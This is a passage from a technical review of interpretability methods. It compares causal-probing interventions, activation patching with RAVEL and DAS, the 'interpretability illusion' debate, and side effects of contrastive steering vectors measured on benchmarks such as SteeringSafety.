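Removal also needs a different measure of completeness, because it has no target value. Canby and colleagues set the goal at equal probabilities for all values and rescale the distance from that goal so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. For two values, this gives *C* = 1 − 2|*p* − 0.5|, where *p* is the probability of "plural". They reason that an activation with no information about number should not favour either value. However, a validation probe might instead output the frequencies in its training data, where about 70 per cent of subjects are singular, and a perfect removal would then score only about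 0.60.

### Results across models and layers

In BERT's final layer, AlterRep was clearly the best method. With each method at its most reliable setting, AlterRep had a completeness of 1.000 and a selectivity of 0.716. FGSM had a completeness of 0.892, but its selectivity was only 0.399, which means that on average it moved the reading of the nearer noun by 60 per cent of the largest possible shift. INLP was the most selective at 0.779, but its completeness was only 0.331. A probe falling back on training frequencies can't fully explain a completeness that low.

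The December 2025 version of the study adds GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models built for research. These models predict the next word instead of filling in a masked one, and their results are very different. The table lists reliability in the final layer. To save computation, Canby and colleagues tested only three of the methods on the two larger Pythia models.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
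|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.464 | 0.106 | 0.739 | 0.841 | 0.751 |
| RLACE | 0.429 | 0.495 | 0.627 | – | – |
| AlterRep | 0.835 | 0.427 | 0.717 | 0.597 | 0.519 |
| FGSM | 0.552 | 0.958 | 0.934 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| PGD | 0.509 | 0.980 | 0.943 | – | – |
| AutoAttack | 0.514 | 0.970 | 0.938 | – | – |

A harmonic mean of 0.98 requires both of its parts to be at least 0.96. As measured by the validation probes, PGD on GPT-2 therefore changed subject number almost completely and hardly disturbed the number of the nearer noun. FGSM's selectivity on the four added models was at least 0.85, more than twice its value on BERT.

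Testing more models also changed the conclusion about layers. In BERT, the gradient methods were more reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, but in GPT-2 and the Pythia models the gradient methods were more reliable in every layer. Canby and colleagues had concluded in an earlier version of the paper, which covered only BERT, that linear interventions are more reliable in later layers. In the published abstract, they instead call nonlinear interventions "almost always more reliable than linear interventions".

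Canby and colleagues' main results use MLP validation probes, which might favour the nonlinear methods. To check for this, they repeated the layer tests on BERT and Pythia-160M with linear validation probes. The ranking of the methods stayed much the same, although AlterRep's lead in BERT's later layers shrank.

They cautiously suggest that models may encode number nonlinearly in their middle layers. This explanation should matter least in the final layer, because a single matrix turns that layer's activations into logits, so the relevant information has to be linearly separable there. Yet the gradient methods lead by a wide margin in the final layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, and the linear methods do especially badly in GPT-2's final layer.

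The comparison also varies several factors at once, because FGSM and PGD differ from AlterRep in the kind of probe they use, how they limit the size of the change, and whether they recompute its direction for each activation. An attack on a linear probe with the same limit on the change to each number in the activation would help separate these factors. If it did as well as the attack on an MLP probe, the advantage would come from how the methods compute and limit the change, not from nonlinear encoding.

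### The objection that probe-based changes harm correlated concepts

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) argues that removing a concept with a probe damages correlated concepts. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe, which may partly detect word frequency because the two are correlated. Deleting that probe's direction would then remove some information about frequency too.

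Canby and colleagues reply that researchers had shown these problems only for linear removal methods, and in experiments that tested whether a model could recover the concept after further training. Causal probing tests whether the model already uses the concept, before any further training. They also report that counterfactual methods, which give a concept a new value, do better than removal methods.

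The BERT results support this reply less than they seem to. Kumar and colleagues object to collateral damage, which concerns selectivity, and INLP was more selective than either AlterRep or FGSM. AlterRep and FGSM scored higher on reliability because they were far more complete. On the added models, not every counterfactual method has even this reliability advantage. INLP is more reliable than AlterRep on all three Pythia models, and RLACE is more reliable than AlterRep on GPT-2.

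The results for gradient methods on GPT-2 and Pythia are stronger evidence, since they combine high completeness with high selectivity. But the test is easy, because the grammatical number of the subject is only weakly correlated with that of the nearer noun in this corpus. If the objection is right, the interventions should do more damage where two concepts usually occur together, as a topic and its vocabulary do.

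### A repetition on Llama 3

Khorasani and colleagues applied the same measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024, and to Pythia-70M. They intervened only in the final layer. Besides AlterRep, FGSM and PGD, they tested their own method, which takes its gradient from the difference between two words' logits. On the corpus of Wikipedia sentences they obtained these scores:

| Method | Llama 3: *C* | *S* | *R* | Pythia-70M: *C* | *S* | *R* |
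|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit-difference gradient | 0.941 | 0.812 | 0.872 | 0.934 | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| AlterRep | 0.949 | 0.654 | 0.774 | 0.995 | 0.323 | 0.488 |
| FGSM | 0.581 | 0.334 | 0.424 | 0.439 | 0.996 | 0.610 |
| PGD | 0.540 | 0.415 | 0.469 | 0.712 | 0.532 | 0.609 |

On Llama 3, AlterRep beats both attacks on the probe, which is the order from BERT and the reverse of the order from GPT-2 and the larger Pythia models. On Pythia-70M, the attacks come out ahead again. (A second table in the paper gives PGD a reliability of 0.469 on Pythia-70M, but that row repeats the Llama figures exactly and is probably a copying error.)

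The choice of settings may explain part of the disagreement. Canby and colleagues tried 29 values of *ε* between 0.005 and 5, while Khorasani and colleagues list only 0.5, 1 and 10. If the best value for Llama is below 0.5, all three settings were too strong, which would fit the low selectivity they found. On Pythia-70M, FGSM barely affects the nearer noun but changes the subject too little, while AlterRep changes the subject almost fully but badly disrupts the nearer noun. This difference may also come from settings of very different strength. These results are therefore weak evidence that gradient attacks on probes fail on newer models, though they show that the attacks need careful tuning.

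The success of the logit-difference method does not support nonlinear interventions either. The method's gradient in the final layer is constant for a given pair of verbs, so the 30 steps of size 1 that Khorasani and colleagues take always add 30 times the difference between the two words' output vectors. When they raised only the logit of the desired word, completeness on Llama 3 fell from 0.941 to 0.741, while selectivity stayed at 0.81. Also lowering the original word's logit therefore made the change more complete without measurably increasing the effect on the nearer noun.

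Khorasani and colleagues also used CausalGym, a set of grammatical tests by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), with the type of the most recent preposition as the non-target concept. This choice makes many of the selectivity scores uninformative. In one example, "John walked because", the target is the gender of the next pronoun. The phrase contains no preposition, so an intervention has no non-target value to disturb, and all four methods have a selectivity of 1.000 on the gender test. The scores differ more when the sentences contain prepositional phrases. On subject–verb agreement across such a phrase in Llama 3, selectivity was 0.936 for the logit-difference method, 0.868 for AlterRep, 0.831 for FGSM and 0.365 for PGD.

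### How validation probes can mislead

Validation probes are trained and tested on ordinary activations, where their accuracy is high (97.3 per cent for the subject and 94.4 for the nearer noun in the final layer). An intervention may produce a vector unlike any of these, and a probe still returns a probability for it. The target probe may assign a high probability to "plural" for a vector that later layers would not treat as plural, which inflates completeness. The probe for the nearer noun may also change its output merely because the vector is unusual, which makes the intervention look less selective than it is. Later sections discuss whether changed activations still look natural.

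Adversarial attacks make this problem worse because they are designed to change a classifier's output while changing as little else as possible. Training the two probes on separate data protects against the quirks of one probe, but it protects less well against weaknesses they share, and two probes trained for the same task on the same layer may well have learned similar shortcuts.

Training the validation probes on changed activations would not be a simple fix, because the probes could learn to infer the original value from traces of the intervention, even if the language model never uses those traces.

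A second difficulty is that a probe's reading of a concept can differ from how the model uses it. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a clear example from two models trained on images and text. In both, a probe with access to the whole activation was at least 99.9 per cent accurate at every layer. In Chameleon-7B, an intervention along a single direction at layer 5 worked. In BAGEL, a probe limited to one direction was still 72.9 per cent accurate in the relevant layers, but changing that direction had no spatially selective effect, and nor did changing a larger subspace. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* compared syntax probes with performance on grammatical tests and found mismatches in roughly 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most models.

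Canby and colleagues also checked BERT's behaviour by feeding the changed final-layer activations into its output layer. BERT originally preferred the correct verb form in 98.62 per cent of the test sentences. This accuracy generally fell further when the intervention was more complete, and counterfactual methods reduced it nearly to zero. This is good evidence that the target probe tracks something connected to BERT's choice of verb form.

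A drop in accuracy is not evidence that an intervention is selective. The gradient attacks reduced accuracy most at values of *ε* above the most reliable one, where completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity was much lower. A researcher who chose the setting with the greatest effect on behaviour would therefore have chosen a less selective intervention. Accuracy also depends only on which of the two verb forms is more probable, so it does not measure shifts of probability to unrelated words.

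The number of the nearer noun is also only one of many non-target concepts. A selectivity of 0.96 on it doesn't measure the effect on tense, on whether the subject is a person, or on which action the verb should describe. Canby and colleagues chose a simple task on purpose and say that the framework can take more properties, with selectivity averaged over them. That average can stay high despite serious damage to one concept if the others stay intact, so the individual scores would still matter.

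Neither Canby and colleagues nor Khorasani and colleagues tested activation patching or contrastive activation addition (CAA). The same measures could be used for both methods, since a validation probe can read an activation regardless of how it was changed. For CAA, a researcher could vary *α* in the same way as *ε*. Patching is harder to test fairly on this corpus because naturally occurring sentences rarely come in pairs that differ only in the subject's grammatical number. RAVEL, a benchmark for interchange interventions, supplies such paired inputs.

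## Tests of activation patching with paired inputs

A patch can transfer only what differs between its two inputs, so what a patching experiment can show depends largely on the choice of the second input. In grammar, researchers can often find a minimal pair, which is two inputs that differ in a single respect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives the example of "The manager" and "The managers", which take "is" and "are". Such pairs are rare for facts about people and places, so tests of selectivity for these facts need a different design.

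### What the source input determines

Patching experiments usually label one prompt clean and the other corrupted, and the researcher copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one. Let *M* be the logit of the clean prompt's answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. The normalised logit difference is

(*M*patched − *M*corrupted) / (*M*clean − *M*corrupted)

If *M* is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the result is 3/5, so the patch restored 60 per cent of the difference. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) uses the same formula with only the clean answer's logit as *M*, which doesn't measure changes in the competing answer's logit.

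Wong and colleagues study how models answer multiple-choice questions, and they corrupt the prompts in two ways. One swaps the letter of the correct option and the other swaps its content. In the first case, patching an activation tests whether it carries the letter to be printed. In the second, patching the same activation tests whether it carries the choice of option. They write that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task".

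Suppose a researcher runs a model on "Paris is in the continent of" and "Tokyo is in the continent of", then copies the whole residual stream vector at the city name, at some middle layer, from the Tokyo run into the Paris run. If the model now answers "Asia", information that determines the continent must pass through that vector. But the vector may also encode Japan, the Japanese language and the city's latitude, and the patch transfers all of them. After the same patch, the model may well complete "People in Paris speak" with "Japanese". The large change in the model's answer shows that the information is present at that layer and position, but the patch doesn't isolate the concept of a continent.

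No city differs from Paris only in its continent, so choosing better input pairs can't isolate that attribute. The researcher has to swap only part of the vector and then check whether the model's answers about the city's other attributes change.

### Learning which part to swap

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, learns the basis for a distributed interchange intervention. The new coordinates are a rotation of the activation, *z* = *Qh*, and the researcher swaps the first *k* of them. If *W* contains the first *k* rows of *Q*, the patched activation is

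*h′* = *h* + *WᵀW*(*h*(source) − *h*)

which is a partial patch with *P* = *WᵀW*. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines whether vectors patched in this way still resemble natural ones, a question for a later section.

Training *W* requires pairs of inputs and, for each pair, the answer the model should give if only the target concept changed. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that answer after the swap. Gradient descent adjusts *W* while the model's weights stay fixed. Training therefore determines the subspace, but the values swapped into it come from a real input. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a variant, Boundless DAS, that also learns how many coordinates to swap.

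The researcher then tests *W* on new pairs and measures the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the model gives the expected answer. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) evaluates DAS this way.

A swap can achieve high accuracy on the target without being selective, because this loss does not penalise side effects. For example, the original DAS study found a subspace that perfectly controlled a network's judgement of whether one word entails another, but that subspace could be broken down into parts that encoded the words' identities. Swapping it changed the judgement by carrying over information about the words themselves.

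### How RAVEL scores a swap

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether an interchange intervention can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. Its dataset covers five types of entity.

| Entity type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3,552 | country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, timezone |
| Nobel laureate | 928 | field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender |
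| Verb | 986 | definition, past tense, pronunciation, singular form |
| Physical object | 563 | biological category, colour, size, texture |
| Occupation | 799 | duty, gender bias, industry, work location |

For each attribute, a method proposes a feature, meaning the part of the activation to swap. Suppose the target is a city's country. The Cause score is the share of prompts about the country on which the patched model gives the source city's country. The Iso score, short for isolation, uses prompts about the other attributes. It is the share on which the model still gives the original city's value, averaged over those attributes. If a patch from Tokyo makes Paris a city in Japan, the model should still answer that people there speak French and that the city is in Europe. The Disentangle score is

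Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

The source prompt may ask about some attribute or merely mention the entity, as in "Tokyo is a large city".

Huang and colleagues ran the test on the 32-layer model Llama2-7B, using 2,800 entities. Before any intervention, the model's accuracy on the entities' attributes was between 94 and 97 per cent, depending on the type of entity. They intervened on the residual stream at the last token of the entity's name. One version of the test holds out entities and another holds out prompt templates, so a feature has to work on cases outside its training data.

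The methods differ in how they find the feature. Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates activations into the directions along which they vary most. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) expands each 4,096-number activation into 16,384 features. In both cases, a linear classifier for the attribute then selects which components to swap. RLAP swaps the directions that the adversarial probe RLACE would delete. Differential binary masking (DBM) learns which individual neurons to swap, and DAS learns a subspace. MDBM and MDAS, the multi-task versions of DBM and DAS, add a loss that penalises changes to the other attributes.

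| Method | All types, new entities | All types, new prompts | New cities: Cause | New cities: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | 42.2 | 35.2 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 | 51.6 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | 61.0 | 52.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

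The first two columns of numbers are Disentangle scores. An intervention that does nothing would get a Cause score of about 0 and an Iso score equal to the model's ordinary accuracy, for an average of about 48. PCA therefore did worse than leaving the model alone, and the SAE did about as well. A patch that transferred every attribute perfectly would score 50. Swapping the whole vector scored only about 40, which implies that roughly a fifth of the answers matched neither entity.

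DAS and MDAS clearly beat these baselines. For the country of new cities, DAS had a Cause score of 83.8 and an Iso score of 30.1, while MDAS had 65.6 and 82.7. MDAS's extra loss made the swap much more selective but somewhat less complete. Swapping a feature with more dimensions generally had the opposite effect, raising Cause and lowering Iso.

Averaging the Iso and Cause scores can also hide a failure. On new verbs, the averages were close, at 49.5 for MDAS and 51.8 for DAS. But MDAS had an Iso score of 90.2 and a Cause score of 8.8, so it hardly changed anything, while DAS scored 51.3 and 52.3. The harmonic mean, which Canby and colleagues use, would be about 16 for MDAS and 52 for DAS.

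When the entities were familiar and only the prompts were new, linear probes at layer 7 predicted nearly every attribute perfectly, but RLAP's Disentangle score was 50.9. Probe accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether an attribute could be changed without affecting others.

The SAE's low score is weaker evidence against dictionary features than it appears. The autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so inserting its output changes the activation before any swap. The classifier also selected features by how well they predicted the attribute, whereas DBM and DAS selected theirs by how the swap affected the answer, so the comparison varies both the basis and the selection rule.

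### Attributes that resist separation

Some attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, were hard to separate with every supervised method, though language and continent could be separated. With ordinary DAS, almost any change to a city also changed its continent and timezone, and swapping the continent feature changed the timezone answer 62 per cent of the time. Timezone answers often begin with a continent's name, as in "Europe/Moscow", so part of this overlap comes from their wording.

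A perfectly selective intervention can also get a low Iso score. A city's country determines its continent, so if the model computes the continent from the country, changing only the country should change the continent too, and RAVEL would count this as a side effect. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some pairs of attributes may be inseparable in a given model, and treat this as a finding about how the model organises knowledge. The score alone does not show whether a feature contains both attributes or only one, which later layers use to compute the other.

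The Iso score of the country feature that MDAS found rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. Its Cause score, which measures only whether the country changed, was already fairly high at layer 8, so a researcher using that score alone would have had little reason to prefer the later layer.

### Later results on the same data

Research since 2024 has mostly moved to newer models. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the token positions and construct the features to swap, and they report the best results on RAVEL for Llama3-8B. They also discuss the risk that such a flexible method may inject new information into the model instead of finding information already there. *MIB* (2025) confirms on newer models that swapping the whole vector fails for city attributes. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applied MDAS to the language attribute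 in Llama-3.1-8B and found that layer 14 was the best site.

Several groups have used the data to test SAEs. *SAEBench* (2025) replaces the classifier with a mask trained to select which features to transfer from Tokyo to Paris, so the selection depends on the effect of the swap. In *AdaptiveK* (2025), an SAE that varies the number of active features scored about 0.65 on Iso and about 0.6 on Cause, roughly double the Cause score of other SAEs at similar sparsity. *C²R* (2026) made SAEs less prone to two known faults, splitting one concept over several features and absorbing one feature into another, but their RAVEL scores stayed about the same.

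*From Directions to Regions* (2026) compares methods layer by layer for the country attribute in Llama-3.1-8B. An SAE peaked at 57.6 in layer 14 and DBM at 60.4 in layer 15, but both fell to 50–51 in the last layers. A method based on the local geometry of activations reached 63 from layer 17 onward. In the scoring protocol that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) describes for RAVEL, half the test pairs ask about the attribute being changed, so an intervention with no effect would score about 50. Even the highest of these scores is therefore only modestly better than doing nothing. The scores can't be compared directly with the 2024 figures because the models, prompts and scoring differ.

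There are still few competing methods. A 2025 competition included RAVEL in its track on locating concepts, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports entries from only one team.

### Can a patch create the pathway it appears to find?

RAVEL judges a swap by the model's answers. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a patch can produce the right answers through a route that the model does not normally use. Consider a patch along one direction *v* of length 1:

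*h′* = *h* + (*v* · *h*(source) − *v* · *h*) *v*

The patch measures the difference between the two inputs' activations along *v*, then adds that difference along *v*. The part of *v* that captures the difference is not necessarily the part that affects the output.

The direction *v* is the sum of two perpendicular directions. One is causally disconnected: activations along it differ between the inputs, but later layers don't use that difference. The other is dormant: activations along it could affect the output, but they are the same on both inputs. Patching along either direction alone therefore doesn't change the output. Patching along *v* does, because the difference between the inputs along the disconnected direction also changes the activation along the dormant one.

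A network with three hidden neurons shows the arithmetic. For an input *x*, the hidden activation is (*x*, 0, *x*), and the output is 0 times the first neuron plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The network therefore returns *x*. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Let the original input be 1 and the source input 5:

| Patch | Hidden activation | Output |
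|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives exactly the output that the source input would give, without touching the neuron that carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". The source sentence differs only in the order of the first two names. Wang and colleagues had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name. Patching in the opposite position signal should make the model predict "John".

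The researchers used DAS to find one direction inside the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They also tested the gradient of the later heads' attention scores, a direction that needs no training on the model's answers. For each patch, they measured the percentage reduction in the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means that the wrong name is ahead on average.

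| Patch | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient direction in the residual stream | 111.5% | 45.1% |

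The MLP direction lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed, and replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. The residual stream direction passed both checks, although "disconnected" there means only that three of the later heads do not read that part, because every direction in the residual stream is read by some later component. The residual stream direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient direction, so two very different methods found similar directions.

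An MLP allows many such combinations. In GPT-2 Small, its activation has 3,072 numbers, but the output matrix maps them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position must pass through it.

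The same pattern appeared for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, where a patch could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This offers an explanation for the earlier puzzle of why editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when the fact does not seem to be stored in that layer. An edit that works through a dormant pathway is fine for someone who only wants to change the fact, but its success does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

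### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these effects occur but reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often have a disconnected part too.

They apply the test to the third neuron of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the full direction moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the second part alone moves it only to 1.8. This is 20 per cent of the full effect, so the test would reject the correct direction.

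This figure depends on the length of the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which is shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula assumes. If one rescales the vector to length 1, the output becomes 5 and the whole effect returns. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this network it removes the loss. Their broader point still holds. The part of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 that affects the output also points along (0, 2, 1), so it too keeps its whole effect after rescaling. Without rescaling it keeps 40 per cent, more than the correct direction does. Either way, removing the disconnected part fails to expose the misleading direction in the network that illustrates the problem.

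Their other objections concern the evidence from GPT-2. In their own replication, the best MLP direction flipped 4 per cent of the answers and the best residual stream direction flipped 70 per cent, close to the original figures. They read the 4 per cent as a failure to find structure, not as a convincing but false discovery. A change in the logit difference can look large without affecting behaviour. If the model gives the correct name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure by arguing that several components often share a task, so three contributions of this size could together flip the answer.

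Wu and colleagues object that each direction in the factual experiments was trained on a single pair of facts and never tested on others. Such a direction may simply force one answer. This is a strong objection to those experiments, but it does not apply to the experiments with names, where the test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

### What would separate the two views

The disagreement is over whether the MLP plays no part in the task and the patch created a new pathway, or the MLP contains two subspaces that carry the position signal and normally cancel. In the small network, patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, and patching both changes nothing. Replacing the whole MLP activation cannot distinguish between the two descriptions, because both predict little or no effect.

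The two interpretations make different predictions about ordinary inputs. If the two subspaces are real parts of the computation, one should change without the other in some natural sentences, and the model's answer should then shift as predicted from the patch. If the subspaces change together across a wide range of text, only the intervention separates them, which would support Makelov and colleagues' interpretation.

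One can also check whether the swapped part of an activation varies independently of the rest. In the small network it does not, because *x* determines both. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses this idea to divide activations into subspaces that are as statistically independent of each other as possible, and argues that one can then recombine them without creating unnatural activations.

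The existing evidence suggests that the patch created the pathway in this MLP. On the test sentences, the part of the direction that affects later layers barely distinguished the two name orders. The stronger evidence is that Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even larger effect. Random weights contain no mechanism learned in training, so the success of such a patch is not evidence of one.

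A learned direction having a larger effect than a whole-vector patch does not by itself show that the direction is invalid, though. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that the validated direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole vector, 140.7 per cent against 123.6. It adds that the size of the change can't be used to identify an invalid direction either, because a patch along one direction is never longer than the full difference between the two activations.

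Random subspaces are another useful control. On the same name task in GPT-2 Small, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* measured how far the patched logits fell from the expected ones when the target was the position of the repeated name. The error was 16.19 with no intervention and between 2.20 and 2.29 with the trained methods. A random subspace with the same number of dimensions reduced it to 5.87, so most of the improvement did not depend on finding the right directions.

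### Causes that patching misses

Patching can miss real causes as well as produce effects that may be artefacts. Mueller calls one source of missed causes overdetermination, where several causes are each sufficient for the same result. Suppose two attention heads detect a plural subject, and the model writes "are" if either of them does. Replacing either head's output alone with its value from a singular sentence changes nothing, because the other head still signals a plural. A researcher who patches one component at a time would conclude that neither head matters.

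In this example, the direction of the patch matters. If the researcher inserts the plural value of either head alone into the run on the singular sentence, the model switches to "are", so each head shows its full effect. If the model needed both heads to detect a plural, the results would be reversed. Patching a pair in both directions can therefore reveal causes that patching in one direction would miss.

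Backup components are harder to detect because they become active only after the intervention. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) in which later parts of a language model compensated for a disabled component. GPT-2 Small also has backup heads for copying names.

Patching can also miss information because it is spread over several components. When Wu and colleagues patched single heads of layer 8 to find the position signal, no head flipped any answers. Patching the two most important heads together flipped fewer than 20 per cent, while patching the output of the whole attention block flipped about 48 per cent. Each head makes a contribution too small to change an answer alone, rather than duplicating the others, so a count of flipped answers misses it.

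Activation patching can also miss causes when it measures effects only on the model's answer. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder made him duck and ducking saved him, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an early component can affect a later one that matters for the answer without affecting the answer itself. In Pythia-70M, a previous search for components that influence the next number in a list had found a feature for counting upward but nothing that fed into it. Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the answer and found earlier features for individual numbers and for increasing sequences.

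Causes that an intervention misses affect both of RAVEL's scores. A low Cause score may mean that the model stores a second copy of the attribute at another token, where Huang and colleagues did not intervene. A high Iso score may mean that the patch damaged the representation of a city's language, but the model still answered correctly using a copy elsewhere. The intervention is then selective in its effect on behaviour but not on the patched activation.

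Patching components in combination would reveal many of these causes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Even the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining patching with other tests, such as disabling components and patching unrelated states as a control. Replacing a whole layer would catch every copy within it, but it would also transfer all the other differences between the two inputs.

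## Effects of contrastive steering on untargeted behaviour

Unlike a patch made for one prompt, a steering vector stays active while the model generates a whole answer, and researchers reuse it on many kinds of prompts. It can therefore affect behaviour that has little to do with the target. Most of the evidence for these side effects comes from behavioural benchmarks, on which researchers compare a model's answers with and without the vector.

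### The recipe for contrastive activation addition

Rimsky and colleagues start from questions with two answer options, A and B, only one of which shows the target behaviour. If the target is hallucination, a question might be about an event that never happened, where option A is a detailed description of the event and option B is a statement that there is no record of it. They turn each question into two otherwise identical prompts, one ending with the letter of the hallucinated answer and the other with the letter of the honest one.

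The researchers run the model on both prompts and record the activation at the answer letter. By that position the model has processed the question and both options, so the activation can reflect what the chosen letter stands for. For a given layer and *N* questions, the vector is

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(question, letter with the behaviour) − *h*(question, letter without it)]

They compute one such vector per layer and choose the layer by testing how far each vector shifts the model's answers to questions outside the training set. In the 32-layer chat version of Llama 2, they choose layer 13. When the model answers a user, they add *αv* to that layer's residual stream at every token position after the user's prompt. A positive *α* strengthens the behaviour and a negative one weakens it.

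### What the averaging leaves in

*Investigating Bias Representations in LLMs via Activation* applies the recipe to pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences, and claims that subtracting paired prompts removes contextual noise and leaves only the "bias" direction. This claim is too strong, because other systematic differences between the two sets also survive the averaging, as the half unit of B did in the earlier numerical example.

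The answer letter is the simplest example of an untargeted difference that can enter a contrastive steering vector. If the hallucinated answer is option A in 70 per cent of the questions, the vector contains 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of the average difference between an activation at "A" and one at "B". Assigning the hallucinated answer to each letter equally often cancels this part.

Style is harder to balance because it is part of the answers. In the example, the hallucinated answer is detailed and confident, while the honest one is short and cautious. If most pairs look like this, subtracting the vector may make the model cautious in general, even on questions it can answer correctly. A researcher who notices the imbalance could add questions where the honest answer is the detailed one.

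A steering vector can also encode the format of the questions used to compute it. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, to compute eight vectors that counter social biases. The vectors improved results by 12.8 per cent on average on BBQ, by 8.3 per cent on a second dataset and by only 1 per cent on StereoSet. The smaller gains on the other datasets may mean that the vectors partly encode how to answer BBQ's questions. But the datasets may also measure different kinds of bias, so the difference in gains alone does not prove that format is responsible.

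### Bias and hallucination as targets

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) tests how steering one behaviour affects many others. The benchmark was first released as SteeringControl, which distinguished primary behaviours, which were steered, from secondary behaviours, which were only measured. The current version has 18 datasets.

| Group | What the tests measure | Steered |
|---|---|---|
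| Bias | Stereotyped answers (implicit) and agreement with toxic statements (explicit) | Yes |
| Hallucination | Mishandling of a supplied text (intrinsic) and unsupported claims (extrinsic) | Yes |
| Refusal | Responses to harmful requests | Yes |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, brand preference, human-like self-description, prolonging conversations | No |
| Reasoning | Simple, expert-level and long-context questions | No |
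| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, and altering a user's opinion while rewording it | No |
| Normative judgement | Everyday moral dilemmas and political opinions | No |

Let *y* be the score on a dataset before steering. The two main measures are

Effectiveness = average over the target datasets of (*y*steered − *y*) / (1 − *y*)

Entanglement = √(average over the other datasets of (*y*steered − *y*)²)

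Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that the intervention achieved. A rise from 0.80 to 0.84 and a rise from 0.40 to 0.52 both count as 0.20. Entanglement measures change in either direction, so a vector that happens to reduce sycophancy gets a worse score than one that leaves it unchanged. This fits the definition of selectivity, but it means that high entanglement isn't always harmful. Averaging can also hide a large change. If one of 16 datasets moves by 40 percentage points and the rest don't change, entanglement is only 0.10.

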